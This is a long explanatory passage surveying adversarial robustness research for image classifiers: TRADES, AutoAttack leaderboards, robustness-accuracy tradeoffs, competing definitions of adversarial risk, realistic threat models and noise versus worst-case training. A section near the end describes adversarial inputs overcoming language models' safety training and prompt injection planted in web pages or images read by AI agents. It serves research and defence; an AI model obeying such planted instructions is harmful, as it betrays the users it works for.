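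Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, whose four attacks include improved versions of PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For adversarially trained models, this accuracy tends to be only slightly lower than the one first reported. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the leaderboard figure for the model Wong and colleagues trained quickly with FGSM as 43.21%, about two points below the 45% they had measured with PGD.

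### From worst loss to worst error

The min-max definition uses the loss, but leaderboards use the robust error, which is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies either as given or after some permitted perturbation. The robust error changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and minimising it is NP-hard in general, even when ε = 0. Training therefore uses the loss as a substitute.

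As noted earlier, a mistake requires a loss of at least 0.69, so the robust error is at most the adversarial risk divided by 0.69. But lowering the risk doesn't always lower the error. Suppose a two-class model has a worst loss of 0.7 on each of ten images. Its adversarial risk is 0.7, and it gets all ten wrong. Another model has a worst loss of 0.01 on nine of the images and 10 on the last. Its risk is higher, about 1.0, but it gets only one wrong.

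Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. The wide CIFAR-10 network in the table had a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7% after ordinary training. After PGD training, its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

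According to Zhang and colleagues, this formally justifies the existence of adversarial examples, since models are vulnerable when many inputs lie near the decision boundary. This is close to restating the vulnerability, whereas the linear, tilting and feature accounts all try to explain why the boundary is so near the inputs.

The split is more useful as a recipe for training. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, minimises

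L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over η in S of L(f(x), f(x + η)),

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second compares the network's answer on the perturbed image with its own answer on the original and doesn't use the label at all. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further, to 5, gained only another 6.0 points of robustness and cost 5.3 points of accuracy.

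With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.9% on unaltered images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model. An entry based on TRADES also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

The second term doesn't match the boundary error exactly. As *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, the term draws the two answers together even when the answer on the original image is wrong. The boundary error excludes those images by definition. A later method, MART, treats correctly and wrongly classified images separately for this reason.

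### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some tasks robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. In their example, one strong feature equals the label y = ±1 with probability 95% and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean μy and variance 1, where μ can be as small as 3/√d. With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the average of all of them matches the label more than 99% of the time.

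An attacker with a max-norm budget of 2μ, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature's mean from μy to −μy, as if the input belonged to the other class. By the theorem, any classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof uses the fact that an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered inputs of that kind make up 5% of the data, so the classifier errs on at most a fraction δ/0.05 of them. It can get the attacked inputs right only by erring on their unaltered lookalikes, so it gets at most the same fraction of the attacked inputs right. Those attacked inputs are 95% of the total, which limits accuracy under attack to 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ, and including the remaining 5% doesn't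 raise the bound. The bound holds for every possible classifier, so more training data can't help. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images the benefit disappeared, and eventually adversarial training made ordinary accuracy worse. This may explain why adversarial training improved test error in 2014. The network used then had no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged, and it overfitted without adversarial training, so it was probably short of data even with all of MNIST.

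The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs resemble the artificial task. If any two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. Tsipras and colleagues' normal distributions overlap, so their task can't meet this condition. An example by Zhang and colleagues, in which the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε, can't meet it either. In that example, a perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%.

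*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) offers some evidence that the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training depends on the method. A network with separate modes for clean and attacked inputs reached 83.36% on ImageNet in its clean mode, compared with 82.64% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 the best result was 97.07%, compared with 94.63%. Adversarial training can therefore help a network classify ordinary images, but these figures are for the clean mode, so they don't show that a single mode can be both highly accurate and highly robust.

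So far, robust models have mostly been less accurate than ordinary models on unperturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. For the 90 robust models with a published baseline for exactly the same architecture, accuracy was on average 4.0 to 14.0 points lower, depending on the benchmark. In the best case, an ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. Bunzel also reports a larger average gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, using stand-ins where no exact match exists. That figure looks too high, because the 95.34% baseline for the top CIFAR-100 model appears to be an accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10.

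The average drop in ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether robustness requires a drop, since it reflects the training methods that people have tried. The drop has also shrunk. The average ordinary accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel lists these as the most robust models on RobustBench in July 2026:

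| Images and budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack rose from 46% against PGD in 2017 to 75% under a stronger test, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose too. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

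All four leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that changes a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it replaces any feature value close to that feature's average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This also flattens the response near the average, so gradients vanish there. Masked gradients have misled evaluators before, so these records deserve somewhat more caution than those of plain adversarial training.

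The leaderboard may not include the highest ImageNet result, since adversarial training of a very large vision transformer on web-scale data has beaten an earlier record by 11.4 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial training at a similar scale for a version of CLIP, a model that connects images and text. It was trained on more than five billion samples, most at a reduced image size and with only two attack steps each.

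Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what scale buys on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, using a form of TRADES. They then fitted the loss with

A/N^a + B/D^b + C,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and B and C depend on image quality. The fit showed that the previous record holder, at 70.69%, was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many weights reached 71.59% with the same computation. A larger run, on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

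The same fit predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The exact figures mean little because they are extrapolated from runs of at most somewhat over 10²¹ operations, and they also assume the same architecture and training method throughout. Still, the curve suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem soon. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger language models are not consistently more robust either.

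To find the cause of the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. By the study's criteria, 727 of the images no longer clearly showed an object of the original class, and some clearly showed a different one.

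## Whose label counts as correct, and which attacker the definitions describe

Leaderboards compute robust error by comparing a model's answer on an altered image with the original image's label. This is fair only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, and Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that clearly showed a different object. Leaderboards count a model as wrong for naming the new object, even though that answer is correct in the ordinary sense.

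### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of adversarial risk in the literature that differ in what they compare the model's answer with. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, contrast two of them under other names. In the table, f(x) is the model's answer and c(x) is the true label. Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a random input x has a permitted perturbation η that meets the condition listed.

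| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | f(x + η) ≠ f(x) | prediction change | none |
| Original label | f(x + η) ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance | constant-in-the-ball |
| True label | f(x + η) ≠ c(x + η) | error region | exact-in-the-ball |

Suppose each input is a single number, its true label is its sign, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.1. If the attacker moves x = 0.05 to −0.05, a classifier that always gives the right sign changes its output from "positive" to "negative". This is a failure under the prediction-change and original-label definitions, but not under the true-label definition, because −0.05 is negative.

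If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, three simple classifiers have these risks:

| Classifier | Prediction change | Original label | True label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Always answers "positive" | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| Switches at 0.05 instead of 0 | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |

The constant classifier is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition, although it is wrong half the time. The original-label definition counts the constant classifier's errors but gives the same score to the perfect classifier and the one with the misplaced boundary. Only the true-label definition ranks all three classifiers sensibly.

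Diochnos and colleagues state when the definitions agree. If no permitted perturbation changes the true label, the original-label and true-label definitions are equivalent. If the model is also right on every unaltered input, the prediction-change definition matches them too.

Without those conditions the gap can be large. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is "yes" when three particular bits are all 1. A learned classifier says "yes" only when those three bits and 17 others are all 1, so it almost always says "no". Changing the classifier's answer takes about ten flipped bits on average, and making its answer differ from the original input's true label takes about nine. But an attacker can make the answer wrong with an average of only 1.5 flips, because setting the three bits to 1 changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier almost always still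 says "no". Diochnos and colleagues point out that a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, often produces rules that require too many bits to be 1.

They recommend the true-label definition, and so do Gourdeau and colleagues, but it is hard to use because a test set labels only the original images, not every altered version. The definition also judges a classifier on inputs that never occur in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input agree and the true label is one of them, but no amount of data shows which. A classifier that copies the first bit is right on every unaltered input, but if the label is the second bit, an attacker can make it wrong every time by flipping one bit. Any classifier's risk under attack is at least 50% for one of the two possible labeling rules.

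The original-label definition has the opposite weakness. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the attacker's budget grows to cover the whole input space, the best classifier under this definition always gives the same answer, whereas the best classifier under the true-label definition is still the one that labels every input correctly.

### What each theorem is about

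The theorems on random networks use the prediction-change definition, since an untrained network has no correct labels to compare its predictions with. A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. The second term of TRADES also penalises prediction changes, by comparing the model's outputs before and after the perturbation.

The min-max loss of Mądry and colleagues uses the original label, as do most proofs of a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, including those in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020). Some of these tradeoffs disappear under the true-label definition, where each altered input is judged by its own true label. In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating stripes, switching to this definition reduces the perfectly accurate classifier's error from 100% to zero.

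The example by Tsipras and colleagues is less clear-cut. The attacker shifts many weak features so that they indicate the other class. If the true label of an altered input is whichever label is more probable for an unaltered input like it, then a classifier that always gives the more probable label makes no mistakes, and there is no tradeoff. But if the weak features stand for patterns that people can't see, a person would keep the original label, so the original-label definition is the right one and the tradeoff is real.

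Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about the unit cube also uses the original label. When its bound is informative, it applies even to a classifier that labels every point correctly, so the adversarial examples it guarantees need not be mistakes.

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar theorem using the true label, so the errors it counts are genuine mistakes. If inputs are random strings of n bits and a classifier errs on 1% of them, changing about 1.17√n bits per string is enough to raise its error to 50%, and changing 2.34√n bits raises it to 99%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 and 234 bits. The result holds for any classifier with that initial error rate, but not for a perfect classifier. It also requires every string to be equally likely, which is far from true of images.

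In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) connect the measurable definition to the one that matters. They assume that natural inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input. Under these assumptions, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on its accuracy against true labels under any attack within ε. They call the assumptions mild, which seems right for small budgets, but whether the assumptions hold depends on how ε is chosen.

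### How the 2014 paper justified its budgets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* justifies small perturbation budgets with the limited precision of digital images. This justification fits the paper's panda example, where ε = 0.007 was about the smallest difference in pixel value that an 8-bit image can encode.

It doesn't fit MNIST, where ε = 0.25 is about 64 steps of an 8-bit image. The defence in a footnote is instead that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still easily read the perturbed digits.

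The point about ink is stronger than it seems, because if every pixel is 0 or 1, rounding each altered pixel to the nearer value recovers the original exactly for any ε below 0.5. The digits are in effect 1-bit images, and the perturbation is smaller than their precision. But people don't round pixels when they look at an image. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can dim the original strokes from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the background from 0 to 0.4, leaving only a faint difference in grey between them. The claim that people can read the digits was also based on FGSM perturbations, which look like static, but an attacker can use any pattern of the same size.

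*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) sets a stricter standard, requiring ε to be small enough that we know in advance the class can't change. It puts this limit at about 0.1 in the max norm for nearly binary images such as MNIST, and considers the max norm more suitable for them than the Euclidean norm. One reason to agree is that an attacker can concentrate a Euclidean budget on a few pixels. A budget of 5 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, which can redraw part of a digit.

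No choice of norm removes the problem for photographs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large perturbation in every common norm. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that an obvious change can be the same size as an imperceptible one. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph was a change with a Euclidean length of 19, and random static of the same length was imperceptible. With a budget of 19, a classifier must therefore either ignore the pineapple or be vulnerable to some of the static.

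They also proved that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

### Small perturbations that change the correct answer

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked robust models with what they call invariance adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. For each MNIST test digit, their program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary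 ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits whose label changed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Max norm 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Max norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Max norm 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Max norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| Few pixels changed, by any amount, automated | 55% |

The successful attacks in the last row changed 26 pixels on average, which corresponds to a Euclidean length of at most 5.1. The 2017 study that counted dozens of adversarial directions around MNIST digits used almost the same budget, 5, so some of the perturbations it allowed could have changed the correct answer.

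Mądry and colleagues reported 89.3% robust accuracy at the budget of 0.3. On the digits that people relabelled at this budget, their network gave the new label 0% of the time, compared with 33% for an undefended network. The definitions nearly imply this result, because a model that keeps the original label throughout the permitted set must be wrong wherever the true label changes inside it. The experiment's new finding is that such changes exist at a budget researchers had treated as safe.

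A mathematical proof of robustness gives no protection against this. One model had a proof that it would keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered only agreement with the original label, which is the wrong label when a perturbation changes the digit people see.

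Training can produce such a model because the data never contain the relabelled digits. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign as the first in the training data but has no real connection to the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands any max-norm perturbation up to 0.99. An attacker with a budget slightly above 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. The second feature is a counterpart to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, because it is useful and very robust but still the wrong one to rely on.

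Lowering the budget didn't fully solve the problem. On digits altered by larger amounts, even MNIST models trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained with large budgets were still worse than the undefended network.

MNIST budgets are unusually large. CIFAR-10 researchers mostly use 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and they mention defences trained at 32/255, a budget that is probably too large. The problem is smaller at 8/255, but the images Bartoldson and colleagues examined suggest it has become noticeable for the best models.

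### Looking for an attacker who needs tiny changes

Even a budget that never changes a label needs an attacker who would respect it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker must make changes that nobody can detect, and found no compelling case. They describe several attackers with looser limits:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers put up with obvious cropping.
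- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can compose it from scratch.
- A thief facing a stolen phone's face recognition can show it anything at all.

Being hard to notice helps some attackers, for instance by letting them reuse an attack for longer. It is rarely a condition of success.

The most common example in the literature is a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing one anyway.

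"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Most defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Against the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker trying random images would need about 21 attempts on average if the network had ordinary training, but only 8 if it had PGD training.

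Robustness to small changes also did not protect against large, obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same group's robust MNIST network by changing only background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed legible. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Without access to the network's weights, they could still cause an error after a median of six tries by drawing a random line across the image.

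Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the paper with part of this argument. He argues that errors matter more to security when an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models, so a count of errors on random inputs can be misleading. The inputs FGSM finds are a vanishingly small set, but they are predictable and nearly always fool an undefended model. Goodfellow proposes weighting ordinary and robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, PGD training lowers ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 42.3 points. It is therefore worthwhile if more than about 16% of inputs come from an attacker who uses PGD at that budget, assuming that all errors are equally harmful. Few systems are attacked that often, although one successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary error.

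### The small ball as a minimum standard

Defenders of the standard threat model mostly accept that it is unrealistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that a model can resist small perturbations and still fail against realistic attacks, but holds that a model that doesn't resist small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so a certificate has to use a simpler measure of distance. They also note that researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the changes to the pixels.

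Passing the small-ball test is necessary for robustness only under two conditions. First, ε must be too small to change the true label, because above that size a good classifier should fail the test on some inputs. Second, the attacker must be able to set every input value. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control each pixel that the camera records, so a car's classifier could fail the test and still resist that attacker. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this threat model is too weak because real attackers aren't confined to the ball, and too strong because they often can't reach all of it.

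The small ball is easier to justify as a research problem than as a security standard. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 researchers intended it as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that solutions would generalise. The ball makes evaluation possible because every point in it is given the known label of the image at its centre. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to optimising the robustness measure directly, and they didn't seem to generalise.

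Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, agree that robustness within a small ball is a toy problem, and they describe it as largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that researchers who can't solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving the vaguer ones that language models raise. This is a good reason to keep using the problem to measure progress, but it doesn't show that solving it would make any particular product safer.

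### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined records of actual attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

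They also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the query count did not reflect the human time involved. Of 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

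This is good evidence that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed the confident errors that gradient attacks often produce. An invisible change to an image might also never reach an incident database. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new search.

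Published success rates for black-box attacks, which rely only on a model's answers, exceed 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial image-classification services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to common mistakes in earlier evaluations.

### Models that take both images and text

Mangal and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which adversarial inputs overcame the safety training of language models and multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. These experiments show that the models are vulnerable, but attackers may not choose to use small image perturbations.

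A user who wants a chatbot to produce forbidden text controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide changes to it from anyone. Rando and colleagues explain that perturbations are usually limited because an image classifier's correct answer depends on the input. If someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct and hasn't been fooled. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input, so there is no original label to preserve and no natural ε. Rando and colleagues also report that people working by hand still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do.

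Small perturbations make more sense as a threat when the attacker and the user are different people. An AI agent may read a web page on which a stranger has planted instructions, which is called prompt injection. If the instructions are hidden in an image, the user may not notice them. But the stranger can use any image that looks innocent, so this attack is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious input than to a small change to a randomly chosen photograph. Most of the prompt injections that Rando and colleagues describe use plain written instructions, which often work. To show that small perturbations are a distinct threat to AI agents, researchers would need to find cases where a hidden change to an image succeeds and a simpler, visible attack fails or gets caught.

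## Training on random noise compared with training on worst-case perturbations

If few real attackers search for the worst perturbation, engineers might train a network on random perturbations instead, which adds almost no computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. A network trained against the worst case should therefore cope with noise too. The paper also argues that such noise is "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples, so training on it gives little protection against an attacker.

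### Why the worst loss bounds the average loss

With a max-norm budget of ε, every sample of uniform noise belongs to the permitted set S, so the loss it causes can't exceed the largest loss in S. The average over many samples can't exceed it either:

average over noise of J(x + η) ≤ max over η in S of J(x + η).

The same proof covers any other noise that stays inside S, but not Gaussian noise, which has no size limit and so sometimes falls outside S.

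The proof holds only for the true maximum, which FGSM may not find when the loss is curved. Suppose an image has a single input value, and changing it by a fraction t of the budget gives a loss of 1 + 0.1t − 0.3t², for t between −1 and 1. The loss rises with t at the original image, so FGSM moves to t = 1, where the loss is only 0.8. The average loss under uniform noise is 0.9, and the true maximum is 1.008. Training on the FGSM example would then minimise a loss that is below the average under noise. Networks that collapse under single-step training are extreme cases of this failure.

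The 2014 objective can also be lower than the average loss under noise because it gives half its weight to the loss on the unaltered image. This can happen even when the attack finds the exact worst case, if the loss is near zero on the unaltered image but high almost everywhere nearby. Doubling the objective makes it an upper bound on the average again, since losses are never negative.

### How much noise and attacks add to the loss

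The second claim follows from expanding the loss around an image. For a small perturbation,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of the loss's second derivatives. Uniform noise has mean zero, so g·η averages to zero. The changes to different pixels are independent, so their products average to zero as well. Only the squares remain, and each averages ε²/3. The two kinds of perturbation therefore raise the loss by about

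- (ε²/6) · tr H for noise, on average, where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives for each pixel separately;
- ε‖g‖₁ for the worst case, to first order.

In the logistic regression model with 784 weights of size 0.05, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. Each entry of the gradient has size 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so ‖g‖₁ is 3.92, and the worst-case perturbation with a budget of ε = 0.25 adds 0.25 × 3.92 = 0.98 to the loss. Each second derivative on the Hessian's diagonal is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.000225, so the trace is 0.176, and random noise with the same budget adds 0.0018, less than 1/500 as much.

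The figure for noise is accurate, but the figure for the worst case is much too low. The attack lowers the correct class's lead from 2.2 to −7.6, which raises the loss by 7.5. The true ratio is about 4,000.

A single noise sample typically changes the loss by about 0.02, which is more than the average suggests, but half of all samples lower the loss. Most of the noisy images used in training are therefore about as easy as the originals.

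The expansion is less reliable for ReLU and maxout networks. Their scores are linear within each piece, so the second derivatives at an image don't capture the bends where pieces meet. The formula can therefore understate the effect of noise that crosses many pieces. The upper bound still holds because it doesn't depend on derivatives.

### The noise experiments of 2014

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained maxout networks on MNIST images with random noise added. One control added either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, and the other added uniform noise. They then attacked the networks with FGSM.

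| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The control with random signs is the stricter test because its perturbations have the same max norm and Euclidean length as those of FGSM and differ only in their signs. Random signs match FGSM's on an average of 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so the network almost never trains on anything close to an FGSM perturbation. The network's error was three points lower than after ordinary training. The paper reports no repeated runs for the controls, so this small gain could be due to chance.

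The paper compares adversarial training to searching the noisy inputs for the hardest ones. Random sampling would be very ineffective for this search. In the logistic regression example, the worst of a million random-sign perturbations would lower the correct class's lead by about 1.7, compared with 9.8 for FGSM.

These experiments don't test noise much larger than the attacker's budget. In the example, uniform noise typically shifts the activation by 0.2, so it would have to be about 48 times stronger to match the attack, and noise that strong would make the digit unreadable. More moderate increases might still help, and later work on certificates uses large Gaussian noise. The controls also leave out noise that is correlated across pixels. The paper doesn't report error rates on noisy inputs, so it doesn't test the upper-bound claim experimentally.

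### Noise and attacks as penalties on the gradient

Engineers were training on noisy inputs long before adversarial examples became a concern, because it can improve accuracy on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained the effect for a network with output y, target t and squared error ½(y − t)². If the noise has variance s² in each input, it adds about

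(s²/2) Σ [(∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²]

to the error. (The paper prints an extra factor of ½ on the second term, which doesn't affect its conclusion.) The second term can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty. But a network that minimises the total error outputs nearly the average target for each input, so y − t averages to nearly zero and the term drops out. What remains penalises the squared slopes of the output. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way to favour smooth functions.

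The equivalence assumes small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, and it describes the solution rather than every step of training. For the log loss of a two-class classifier, Bishop derived a different penalty, which divides each squared slope by y(1 − y). In logistic regression, this penalty equals y(1 − y) times the sum of the squared weights, which is the trace calculated above. It shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so training on small noise does little to constrain a model that already classifies its images well.

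For adversarial training, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss inside the attacker's problem with its straight-line approximation. The defender then minimises

J(x) + ε‖g‖*,

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm, meaning the largest value that g·η can take when η has size 1. A max-norm budget leads to a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and a Euclidean budget to one on its length. If the budget instead limits the sum of all changes, the attacker spends everything on the most sensitive pixel, and only the largest gradient entry counts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the 2014 method, which gives half its weight to unaltered images, corresponds to a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

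Halving ε therefore halves the adversarial penalty but quarters the noise penalty, which is why small noise has so little effect. Lyu and colleagues found that the two penalties resemble each other at second order. For a Euclidean attack of length σ, a further approximation gives an extra term of (σ²/2) tr H, the same as for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. But on an MNIST image, that noise is 28 times longer than the attack. Noise of the same length as the attack would give a term 784 times smaller.

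The gradient penalty is only an approximation, and a poor one at ε = 0.25, where it gives a rise in loss of 0.98 instead of the actual 7.5. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives a guaranteed bound instead. If the loss never rises faster than L per unit of perturbation, the worst loss is at most J(x) + Lε. In the example, L is 39.2, so the loss can rise by at most 9.8, which is much closer to the actual rise.

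Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, but their tests on enlarged images used perturbations about 300 times smaller than 0.25. With larger perturbations, training can exploit the error in the first-order approximation. This happened in Tramèr and colleagues' single-step training, which increased the size of the input gradients that a gradient penalty should shrink.

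### Norms of the loss

Averaging over noise ignores rare perturbations that do great harm, while the worst case ignores how rare they are. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale between the two. For each image, they take the q-norm of the loss over random perturbations,

(average over noise of J(x + η)^q)^(1/q),

and then average over images. With q = 1 this is the objective of noise training. As q grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit the measure becomes the maximum over the permitted set, provided that the loss is continuous and the noise can land anywhere in the set. Suppose the loss is 4 for one perturbation in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The norm is 0.04 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 3.8 at q = 100.

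Intermediate values of q also make sense for Gaussian noise, which has no meaningful worst case because a sample can lie arbitrarily far from the image.

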